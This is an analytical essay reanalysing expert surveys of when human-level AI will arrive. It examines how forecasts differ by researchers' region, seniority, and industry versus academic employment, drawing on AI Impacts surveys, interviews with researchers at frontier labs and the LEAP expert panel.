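The article gives no regional forecast dates, group sizes, plot or statistical test for 2022. The web page where AI Impacts first reported that survey has no regional results either. The 2022 part of the claim therefore relies on the researchers' statement alone.

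For 2023, the appendix plots a forecast curve for each region, based on 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. These are 94% of the 1,714 people who forecast HLMI. According to the caption, people who had studied in Asia gave earlier forecasts, but Grace and colleagues don't report the year by which any region gave HLMI a 50% chance, or any test of the difference. The only regional gap they quantify is in a separate appendix on participation bias, where respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from all other regions combined.

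They do not explain how they calculated the 11-year gap. It is presumably the difference between the years by which each group gave HLMI a 50% chance, because answers of "never" make an average of individual dates useless. It is also unclear whose answers they used. The passage describes a random sample of 369 respondents whose details the team had looked up in public sources, only about 230 of whom would have given an HLMI forecast, but the regional plot covers 1,609 people.

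A gap estimated from fewer people is less precise. If individual forecasts varied as much as in 2016, an 11-year gap would have a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 15 years among 1,609 people and roughly 3 to 22 years among 230.

### Whether the differences were significant

The 2023 claim is easy to believe without a printed test. The 2016 regression had a standard error of 0.21 for the comparison between North America and Asia, with 64 and 68 people in the two groups. Standard errors shrink as groups grow, so for the same spread of opinion the 2023 groups would give about

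0.21 × √[(1/624 + 1/414) / (1/68 + 1/64)] ≈ 0.08.

With an error that small, the regional difference would be significant at the 5% level even if North American forecasts were only 16% longer than Asian ones. The 11-year gap implies a much larger difference.

The same calculation for 2022 needs more guesswork. That survey produced 461 HLMI forecasts, and 27% of its respondents did not finish the questionnaire. If the questions about respondents' backgrounds came at the end, as in 2023, and the mix of regions was similar, roughly 130 forecasts came from Asian graduates and 90 from North American ones. North American forecasts would then have to be about 40% longer for the difference to be statistically significant. In the 2016 and 2019 regressions they were 190% and 64% longer, so a significant result in 2022 would be expected, though the actual figures would be better evidence.

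The three surveys are not fully independent. AI Impacts helped run all of them with nearly identical questions, and some people answered more than one. For 2022, the organisers wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to compare the same people's answers over time.

The claim about all three surveys does not appear in the January 2024 preprint, where Grace and colleagues discussed region only for 2023 and gave the 11-year figure in the main text, under a heading on demographic differences. In the journal version, they kept that figure only in the appendix on participation bias, added the claim about all three surveys to the main text, and listed regional differences among the patterns that had stayed constant over the years. They also revised what they wrote about characteristics other than region, from most of them having "showed minimal influence" on forecasts to most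 having no statistically significant association with them. The team therefore seems to have run significance tests that it did not publish.

### Why 11 years and 44 years are not comparable

The measured regional gap was 44 years in 2016 and 11 in 2023, but for two reasons this does not mean that the gap shrank by three quarters.

First, the two figures compare Asian graduates with different groups. The 44-year gap is between Asian graduates and North American graduates, who gave the latest forecasts of any large group in 2016. The 11-year gap is between Asian graduates and everyone else, about half of whom had studied in Europe. European forecasts fell between the Asian and North American ones in 2016, so including Europeans narrows the gap.

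Forecasts also became shorter overall. The year by which respondents as a whole gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 45 years ahead in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If every respondent had cut their forecast in the same proportion between 2016 and 2023, the Asian forecast would have fallen from 30 years to 16 and the North American one from 74 to about 39. The gap would have narrowed from 44 years to about 23, but the groups would have disagreed just as much in proportional terms, since North American forecasts would still be two and a half times as long as Asian ones.

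A fairer comparison uses the same two groups in both years and looks at the ratio between their forecasts. The published numbers allow a rough version of this, because when two groups' curves are averaged, the number of years until the combined curve reaches 50% is close to the weighted geometric mean of the groups' separate figures. In the earlier example, Ana's curve reached 50% in 30 years and Ben's in 90. The geometric mean is 52 years, and the averaged curve gave about 50.

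In 2023 Asian graduates made up 39% of respondents whose region was known. If their 50% year was *A* years ahead, everyone else's was *A* + 11, and the overall figure was 24, then

*A*^0.39 × (*A* + 11)^0.61 ≈ 24,

which gives an Asian date about 18 years ahead and a date for everyone else about 29 years ahead. In 2016 Asian graduates made up 32% of the same kind of total and their date was 30 years ahead. If *R* is the date for everyone else, then

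30^0.32 × *R*^0.68 ≈ 45,

which gives about 55 years.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall 50% year, in years ahead | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| Studied in Asia | 30 | No figure in print | About 18 (estimate) |
| Studied anywhere else | About 55 (estimate) | No figure in print | About 29 (estimate) |
| Difference in years | About 25 (estimate) | No figure in print | 11 |
| Everyone else's forecast as a multiple of Asia's | About 1.8 (estimate) | No figure in print | About 1.6 (estimate) |

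By these estimates, the gap between Asian graduates and everyone else fell from about 25 years in 2016 to 11 in 2023, while the ratio between the two groups' forecasts hardly changed, from 1.8 to 1.6. That change is too small to be meaningful, since the 2016 figure comes from only 211 people. The estimates also assume that people of unknown region answered like the rest, which matters more for 2016, when they gave 48 of the 259 forecasts, than for 2023, when they gave 105 of 1,714.

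Both 2023 estimates fall within the 40 years that the fixed-years questions covered, so they also depend less on extrapolated curves than the 2016 North American date did.

The estimated gap between Asian and North American graduates in 2023 depends on the date assumed for European graduates. If North American and European graduates gave the same date, it was about 29 years ahead and the gap was 11 years. If the European date was proportionally halfway between the other two, as in 2016, the North American date was about 35 years ahead and the gap about 17 years. The ratio of the North American to the Asian forecast would then be about 2, compared with 2.5 in 2016. The gap may have narrowed under either assumption. The ratio estimated from the 2019 regression was also smaller than in 2016, though Zhang and colleagues had used a different definition.

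### How large the 2023 gap is

Because the averaged curve rises slowly, a small difference in probability can produce a gap of many years. In 2023 the overall curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If each group's curve is a stretched copy of the overall one, Asian graduates on average gave HLMI a chance of a little under 60% by 2047, and everyone else gave it about 45%. The 11-year gap between the groups would then correspond to a gap of about 13 percentage points.

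Individual researchers differed far more than the regions did. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw 2023 answers. Among respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. The middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, a sevenfold range, while the two regional groups differed by a factor of about 1.6.

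If the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve with the spread found by Adamczewski, a randomly chosen Asian graduate would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen other respondent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no regional difference. Region therefore weakly predicts an individual researcher's forecast.

Respondents seem to have become somewhat more aware of their disagreements. When the organisers asked 671 people in 2023 how far they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist, 44% chose "not much", down from more than half in 2016.

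### Whether the make-up of the sample matters

In 2023, question framing moved the forecast HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 11-year gap between Asian graduates and everyone else. The comparison could therefore be distorted if the two groups saw the framings in different proportions, but random assignment makes a large distortion unlikely in groups of this size.

In a group of 414 people, the share receiving a given framing will usually be within five percentage points of half. A five-point imbalance would move the group's forecast date by about one year. In 2016, when the groups had about 65 people, a twelve-point imbalance would not have been unusual.

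The change in regional mix accounts for about one year of the fall in the overall HLMI forecast, from 45 years ahead in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The Asian share of respondents with a known region rose from 32% to 39% over that period, which by itself would bring the forecast date forward. On the estimates above, a 2023 sample with the 2016 share would have put HLMI about 25 years ahead. The regional mix also cannot account for much of the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023, unless the Asian share rose enormously in that year. The four venues added in 2023 do not explain that fall either, since their respondents gave almost the same HLMI date as those from the original two.

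Asian graduates were also less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that people "in Asia" responded at 84% of the average rate. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) describes this group as people who did their undergraduate study in Asia, which would match the grouping used in the regional forecasts. The payment service may have contributed, because it could not send rewards to every country and some people could only choose a charitable donation. The organisers had found that payment raised the response rate, but did not examine whether this affected the regions differently.

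Grace infers that an unbiased survey would have found an earlier date for HLMI. If Asian graduates responded at 84% of the average rate and made up 39% of respondents, they made up about 46% of the people contacted. Reweighting the estimated dates to that share brings the overall forecast forward by less than a year. The bias could be larger only if the Asian graduates who didn't respond would have given different forecasts from those who did, and nobody has data on that.

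### Reanalyses and the 2024 survey

Outside analysts have had access to the 2023 data since the preprint appeared. Adamczewski rebuilt the analysis with open code, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) notes that anyone can use that code for their own analyses. The reanalysis changed how to fit, combine and present all respondents' forecasts, and none of its main changes concerned differences between groups. No one seems to have published a reanalysis of the open data by region.

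Adamczewski's results still make it unlikely that the choice of curve created an 11-year gap between regional 50% years. The gamma curve cannot always pass through a respondent's three points, but even the worst fits matched the 50% point and badly missed only the 10% or the 90% one. Replacing the gamma with a more flexible curve also made only a small difference to the overall forecast.

The method of averaging matters more. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, gives lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. The size of this effect depends on how lopsided opinion is, so the two methods could produce different regional gaps if one region has more people who think HLMI is nearly impossible this century. Zhang and colleagues used medians of the curves' parameters in 2019, so a proper comparison of all four surveys would apply one method to every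 dataset. AI Impacts has put anonymised responses from 2022 and 2023 online, and anyone who could match them to regions could do the calculation fairly easily with the open code.

Such a reanalysis could also cover full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2016, the gap between Asian and North American graduates was 64 years for FAOL, wider than for HLMI. In 2023, 774 people forecast FAOL, but Grace and colleagues published no regional split for it or for any single occupation. The overall FAOL date moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, but without that split it is unknown whether the regions still disagree about when jobs will be automated.

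AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that its results were "coming soon". As of May 2026, that was still the blog's newest post, and no regional results from the 2024 survey seem to have appeared. The most recent regional forecasts therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

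## Seniority and citation count

Neither career stage nor citation count predicted when respondents expected HLMI in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, and neither had a significant effect in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey or Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. These results make a difference as large as the 2016 regional gap unlikely, but the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences between junior and senior researchers.

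### The regressions of 2016 and 2019

The 2016 team standardised seniority and the logarithm of citations, so each coefficient describes the effect of a change of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). They did not publish the standard deviations, but their tests comparing respondents with non-respondents imply that one standard deviation was roughly eight years of seniority or an eightfold difference in citations.

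The 2019 table of coefficients gives no units, but its standard errors suggest that Zhang and colleagues also standardised seniority and citations. About half of their respondents saw each question framing, so the framing variable has a standard deviation of about one half. A standardised variable has a standard deviation of one, so its standard error should be about half that of framing, or 0.098. The reported standard errors are 0.087 for seniority and 0.113 for citations. If the seniority coefficient were the effect of a single year, its standard error would be about a sixth as large.

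| Survey and measure | Coefficient (standard error) | Forecast multiple per standard deviation | 95% interval for the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, years since starting PhD | 0.097 (0.131) | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| 2016, citations (log) | −0.103 (0.133) | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| 2019, years since first degree | −0.070 (0.087) | 0.93 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| 2019, citations (log) | 0.084 (0.113) | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.36 |

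All four intervals include 1, the value for no effect, but they also include effects large enough to matter. In 2016, researchers with about eight more years of seniority, but the same citation count and region, gave forecasts an estimated 10% longer, though the data are consistent with anything from 15% shorter to 42% longer.

The uncertainty is greater for larger differences in seniority. A new PhD student and an established professor might be three standard deviations, or more than twenty years, apart. If each extra year has the same proportional effect, the 2016 interval for that comparison runs from 0.85³ to 1.42³, or from 0.6 to 2.9. The regional ratio was also 2.9, so the 2016 data alone cannot rule out an equally wide gap between students and professors.

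Greater seniority went with slightly later forecasts in the 2016 survey and slightly earlier ones in the 2019 survey, and the reverse was true of citation count. If age made researchers more conservative, greater seniority should have gone with later forecasts both times. Averaging the two surveys, weighted by precision, gives forecasts 2% shorter per standard deviation of seniority (ratio interval 0.85 to 1.13) and 1% longer per standard deviation of citations (0.85 to 1.19). Over three standard deviations, the seniority interval runs from 38% shorter to 45% longer, which excludes a ratio of 2.9 in either direction. The pooling is rough, since the two teams counted seniority from different starting points and defined HLMI differently.

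Seniority and citation count tend to rise together, which makes each coefficient harder to interpret. The seniority coefficient compares people with the same number of citations, such as a student and a researcher with twenty years' experience who each have 300. But people who ask whether senior researchers think differently usually want to compare a student with few citations to a professor with many. For someone one standard deviation higher on both measures, the coefficients sum to −0.006 in 2016 and 0.014 in 2019, so the forecast changes by about 1% or less. Neither team published enough information to calculate a confidence interval for these sums.

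A regression of this kind fits a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so it could miss a pattern in which mid-career researchers differ from both students and professors. Both teams drew forecast curves by quartile, which could show such a pattern. However, they did not report the years when those curves reach 50% or any tests for the curves, and each quartile had only about 40 to 65 people.

### The 2023 curves

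The 2023 survey had eight times as many respondents as the 2016 one, but its comparison by seniority covers no more people. Of the 1,714 respondents who forecast HLMI, the quartile curves cover 208 for time in field and 229 for citations, while the regional curves cover 1,609. The two seniority counts are about what we would expect if those curves used only the random sample of 369 respondents.

Grace and colleagues report no coefficient, 50% year or named test to support the words "did not have a significant effect", but the group sizes suggest how large a difference a test could have detected. The first quartile for time in field has 65 people and the last has 59, about the same as the Asian and North American groups of 2016. With a similar spread of opinion, the standard error would be about 0.22, and one quartile's forecasts would have to be about 50% longer than the other's for the difference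 to be significant.

A seniority gap nearly as large as the 2023 regional gap, which had an estimated ratio of 1.6, could easily have gone undetected. It is therefore misleading to compare the two results as if the same 1,700 people had shown a difference by region and none by seniority.

### Senior researchers who did not reply

In all three surveys, respondents tended to be less cited than non-respondents. The average 2016 respondent had 2,741 citations and had started a PhD 8.6 years earlier, while the average non-respondent had 4,528 citations and had started 11.1 years earlier. Both differences are statistically significant. In 2019, respondents had an average h-index of 14.4, against 19.7 for non-respondents. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. A third of the 2019 respondents were still doing a PhD, compared with a fifth of non-respondents.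 In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

This shortage probably had little effect on the overall HLMI date. The 2.5-year difference in 2016 is about a third of a standard deviation. Even at the upper end of the seniority interval, it would make non-respondents' forecasts only about 12% longer, assuming they thought like respondents of the same seniority.

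The assumption that opinion affects willingness to reply equally in both groups is harder to accept when comparing junior and senior researchers. A busy professor who answers a survey on "the future of AI progress" may enjoy speculating about it more than colleagues who delete the email. The 2023 invitations also linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so recipients could find out what the questions were likely to be. If opinion affects willingness to reply more among senior researchers than among junior ones, the results could hide a real gap or show a false one.

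The median respondent in 2016 was six years into their career, and the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. The top quartile by time in field therefore consists mostly of mid-career researchers, and the surveys provide little evidence about the most famous researchers.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, of several groups, one of them drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors. That group's median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, compared with 2040 for all respondents, or about 1.4 times as far from the survey date. The definition was looser than HLMI, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

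This is the best evidence that eminent researchers are more cautious, but it is weak. The eminent group had at most 100 members. The survey's specialists in general AI also gave 2040, so the ten-year difference may reflect the mix of fields more than eminence. The pooled 2016 and 2019 results are also consistent with a difference this large among people whose citation counts are several standard deviations above average.

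### Seniority and extreme outcomes

Opinions on HLMI's long-run effects on humanity do seem to differ with time in the field. Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents how likely various effects were, and 57.8% of all participants gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Measure of seniority | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
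| Time in current field (5+, 10+, 20+ years) | 54.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% |
| PhD started by (2018, 2013, 2003) | 58.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Citations (100+, 1,000+, 10,000+) | 62.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |

The share falls steadily with time in the field. Someone with 25 years' experience counts in all three columns of the first row, so the groups overlap and the differences between separate bands must be larger. The median respondent had five years in their area, so the first group is roughly half of the sample. Because the total is 57.8%, the share among the newer half must be about 61%.

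Concern does not change as steadily with citation count. The share falls from 62.3% among people with at least 100 citations to 56.3% at the highest threshold, but it is 57.8% for all participants. If the groups come from the same sample, the share among people with fewer than 100 citations must be below 57.8%. Concern would then be highest among moderately cited researchers and lower among the least cited. The share also falls less by PhD date than by time in the field. Part of the difference may come from people such as a physicist who moved into machine learning three years ago, long after their PhD, and who would count as senior by PhD date but as a newcomer by time in the field.

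Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these answers, but they give no group sizes or statistical tests. If 100 people had 20 or more years in the field, the 95% interval around their 48% would run from about 38% to 58%, which just reaches the overall figure. Because 5% was the median answer, a slight change of mood could also push many people across the 5% threshold.

Even if the trend with time in the field is real, it is a trend in researchers' views on the consequences of HLMI, not on its arrival date. A veteran and a student could both expect HLMI in 25 years, with the veteran considering it much less dangerous.

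### Whether eminent researchers know better

A common argument is that eminent researchers' forecasts deserve more weight because these researchers have watched earlier waves of enthusiasm fade and know where the hard problems lie. Another is that their forecasts deserve less weight because they built their careers on older methods and underestimate newer ones.

Both arguments matter for the overall forecast only if senior researchers give different dates from everyone else. In the pooled evidence, the dates are so close that giving senior researchers double weight, or none, would barely move the 50% year. Either argument could still be right, because the effects of experience and attachment to old methods could cancel out. Seniority also meant something different in each survey. Respondents to the 2016 survey who were ten years past the start of a PhD had begun in 2006, before neural networks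 came to dominate the field. Their counterparts in the 2023 survey had begun in 2013, when neural networks were already becoming dominant. If forecasts depend more on when researchers trained than on their age, a difference by seniority could appear in one survey and not in the next.

Groups with similar average dates are not necessarily equally accurate. One group's forecasts could be scattered much more widely than another's around the same 50% year, and none of the teams has published the spread of forecasts by seniority. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, points out that experts have no track record in predicting general AI, which makes it hard to judge their calibration (whether events they call 50% likely happen about half the time).

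Shorter-term forecasts can already be scored. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts came closer than superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, but still underestimated progress. This is some evidence that knowledge of the field helps, though Todd compared experts with outsiders, not professors with students. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later. So even if senior researchers did give later dates for HLMI, that alone wouldn't suggest better or worse judgement about the near future.

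No 2025 or 2026 survey seems to have published HLMI forecasts by career stage or eminence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, draws on a panel that compares AI experts with superforecasters and the public.

The older surveys could be used to test more directly whether senior researchers forecast more accurately. Besides HLMI, the 2016 respondents made about 1,200 forecasts of 32 narrower milestones, and the team had collected their citation counts and PhD dates. Zhang and colleagues counted two of those milestones as achieved by the start of 2022. The 2016 respondents had given a 50% chance of AI beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, and it happened in 2020. They had given the same chance of AI beating top poker players by mid-2021, and it happened in 2019. Only 38 and 37 people forecast these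 two milestones, which leaves nine or ten per quartile, too few to compare junior and senior forecasters. Scoring every milestone that has since been reached would give a larger sample. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they intended to score forecasts as more milestones resolved, but they did not mention splitting the scores by seniority.

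## Industry and academia

No conference survey has shown a clear difference between the HLMI forecasts of researchers in industry and those in academia. The surveys group all company employees together, so they can't show whether staff at the few companies building the largest models expect HLMI sooner. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence about those companies. One interviewed their researchers and found them more confident than academics. The other collected forecasts from several kinds of expert and found little difference between them.

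### The conference surveys

In Zhang and colleagues' full 2019 model, academics' forecasts were about 19% longer than those of comparable researchers elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer (coefficient 0.176, standard error 0.177). In a smaller model that includes only citations, employer, conference and familiarity with AI safety, academics' forecasts were 9% longer, with an interval from 22% shorter to 53% longer (coefficient 0.087, standard error 0.174).

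Neither coefficient is significant, but the survey could only have detected a large difference. Academics' forecasts would have had to be about 41% longer to pass the usual 5% threshold. The full model's interval also includes a gap as large as the survey's regional one, where North American forecasts were about 1.6 times as long as Asian ones.

The two categories also overlap. The survey's forecast curves cover 223 people in academia and 87 in "industry and other", a total of 310, but only 289 people forecast HLMI, so at least 21 must be in both. The regression has a single variable for academic work, so a professor with a part-time company job presumably counts as an academic. If such people forecast like their colleagues in industry, the coefficient understates the gap between full-time academics and full-time company researchers.

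For 2023, Grace and colleagues checked whether employer and other characteristics were associated with beliefs about HLMI in a random sample of 369 respondents. They report that most of these characteristics had no statistically significant association. The exceptions they describe concern women and people who had studied in Asia, so employer was probably not significant, though they do not say so outright. They give no separate HLMI dates for industry and academia.

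This check was probably no more sensitive than the 2019 regression. If a quarter of the roughly 230 people in that sample who forecast HLMI worked in industry, and opinions varied as much as in 2016, one group's forecasts would have had to be about 43% longer than the other's to differ significantly.

In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers in industry were slightly more optimistic about the effects of HLMI than those in academia. The median industry respondent gave "extremely good" outcomes a 12.75% chance and "on balance good" outcomes 30%, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in both groups.

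### Who is missing from "industry"

People in industry were 61% as common among the 2023 respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference that Grace and colleagues found between the two groups. In 2019, by contrast, the share in industry was almost the same, at 35% of respondents and 36% of non-respondents, while academics made up 80% of respondents and 68% of non-respondents. The 2019 shares add up to 115% for respondents and 104% for non-respondents, so people who worked in both industry and academia seem to have been especially likely to reply.

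The shortage of industry researchers among 2023 respondents probably had little effect on the overall HLMI date. If a quarter of respondents worked in industry, then so did about 41% of non-respondents and about 39% of everyone contacted. With the 2019 coefficient, correcting the mix would bring the 24-year forecast forward by about half a year, and by less than two years even at the top of the 2019 interval. This assumes that the industry researchers who didn't reply think like those who did, which is doubtful if employees of secretive companies are more reluctant to answer questions about the future of AI.

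The larger problem is that the "industry" category puts researchers who train the largest language models together with those who improve fraud detection at a bank. If a quarter of the industry group worked at the leading AI companies and expected human-level AI in half the time academics did, while the rest agreed with the academics, the industry average would be lower than the academic average by a quarter of ln 2, or 0.173, on the logarithmic scale used in the regressions. Academics' forecasts would then be 19% longer than those of the industry group as a whole.

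That is almost exactly the 2019 estimate. The calculation shows that a twofold gap between staff at leading companies and everyone else could exist without producing a significant difference between industry and academia. It doesn't show that those staff had such short forecasts, since many other combinations would give the same result.

### Interviews with researchers at leading labs

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) separated the leading companies from the rest of industry. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI systems would take over AI research and development. Seven worked at "frontier labs", which they defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities: three professors, a postdoctoral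 fellow and five PhD students. The rest were two researchers at other large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits.

Interviewees differed most clearly on the route to automated AI research. Some thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while others expected major obstacles.

| Where the interviewee worked | Number | View of the route to automated AI research |
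|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | Mostly a clear path |
| Formerly at a frontier lab | 4 | Mixed |
| University | 9 | Spread across the range, with several expecting major obstacles |
| Other company or nonprofit | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

The academics were also more sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace. Every interviewee at a frontier lab described regular discussions of this at work, encouraged by managers. The academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

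Views varied within each group. A professor gave one of the fullest accounts of the clear-path view and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A frontier lab researcher objected to talk of a sudden breakthrough and expected gradual, observable change. A PhD student doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce groundbreaking ideas but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves.

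Field and colleagues did not collect HLMI dates from each group, so their results can't be compared with the 50% years from the surveys. Someone who sees a clear path to automated AI research will probably expect HLMI sooner, but HLMI also requires machines that can do every physical task.

The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven of them came from searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. The team asked for people who might disagree with those already interviewed. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it makes the sample a poor measure of how common each opinion is.

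Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If employer made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

The way the team classified the interviews adds another uncertainty. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort each transcript into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Their published example prompt includes the type of organisation the interviewee worked for. If the other prompts did too, the model could have classified ambiguous answers as more confident when the speaker worked at a lab. Classifying the transcripts again without that information could remove this doubt.

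Interviews reveal the reasons behind forecasts better than surveys do. In a survey, a professor and a lab researcher might both put HLMI 20 years away for incompatible reasons, or give different dates because they imagine different machines. Several interviewees described pressures on both groups that a questionnaire about dates would miss, and explained why they thought their own group differed from the other. These explanations can be tested with other evidence.

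### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best source of numerical forecasts from several kinds of expert. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and asks the same people for new forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first three waves, with 339 experts. The institute chose prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists, and most of the rest are policy specialists. Of the industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

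Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts of AI's capabilities and its effects on society from computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists. Differences between the four groups were "small and rarely statistically significant", and no group consistently expected faster progress than the others.

Experts disagreed widely, but the kind of work they did explained little of that disagreement. When asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the median expert said 60%. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

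LEAP did find differences between experts and the public, which are larger and more distinct groups. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Each of these problems might take a mathematics PhD student several days. Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Both differences were highly significant, so the panel can detect a gap in opinion when the gap and the groups are large enough.

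The survey by Murphy and colleagues is less able to detect a gap between lab staff and academics. If the standard deviation of answers to the Millennium question was about 30 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 76 would have to differ by nearly ten points for the gap to be statistically significant. Between the 20 people at leading companies and the 76 computer scientists, the gap would have to be about 15 points. Murphy and colleagues compared industry as a whole, so their result has the same weakness as those from the conference surveys, although a quarter of their industry group works at leading companies.

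The heads of the leading labs clearly did differ from the panel. According to Murphy and colleagues, these leaders predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario that roughly matched some of those claims, and 28% to a "slow" one in which AI hardly improved on its 2025 level.

The question behind these percentages asked which scenario the panel's members would say in 2030 was closest to the real world, so each answer is partly a forecast of other people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error involving this framing, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

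The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

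The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it is not directly comparable to the 50% years in the conference surveys. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which happens around 2057. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but it is about ten years later than the 2047 that conference authors gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI is the harder target because it includes physical work. The dates probably differ because of who was on the panel and because the panel has to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years.

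The institute's account of the eighth wave does not break down the AGI forecasts by type of expert. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047.

### Better information or selection

If lab researchers do expect faster progress, it may be because they know more. They use models before the public does and see experimental results that their companies never publish. A former frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember what the systems could do two years earlier, and which objections from that time turned out to be wrong. This advantage could grow, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models best at coding and research for their own use.

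Selection may also help explain the gap. Some interviewees at labs said that "deep believers" in rapid progress often leave academia for the labs. If so, much of the gap would exist before they saw any private information. A researcher who thinks HLMI is a century away has less reason to join a company whose stated aim is to build it.

Forecasts can vary widely depending on who is surveyed. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. About three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Part of that 17-year difference reflects the time between the surveys, but people interested enough to enter a forecasting exercise about AI are also likely to differ from people emailed because they published a paper.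 Forecasters who expected HLMI sooner were neither more nor less accurate about 2025's developments.

Self-interest could also lead people at AI labs to forecast earlier dates. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs depend on investors and so benefit from exaggerating what their systems will do. This is a stronger reason to discount company heads' public statements than their staff's anonymous interviews, because anonymous researchers gain nothing from impressing investors. However, years at a company that expects rapid progress could still shape what those researchers sincerely believe.

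Academics have incentives too. One professor said that academic culture treats a lack of criticism as a lack of knowledge. A PhD student said that colleagues might deride anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher suggested that academics feared losing funding over it. University forecasts are therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring exaggeration in industry. Some of the gap may come from academics reporting, or even holding, more cautious views than they would in another setting.

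Better information does not seem to be a full explanation, because people with the same information disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and researchers at the RAND Corporation then checked, describes people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, who reach very different conclusions about timelines. It recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would reduce the effect of self-interest, but an independent forecaster would lack the private information that might make lab forecasts better.

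The former lab researchers went through the same selection as current staff when they joined and saw similar internal evidence, but they no longer work for the companies. If selection on entry or internal evidence fully explained current staff's views, the former researchers should have similar views. Theirs were mixed, which fits equally well with current employment influencing views and with sceptics being more likely to leave. Four people are too few to tell these explanations apart.

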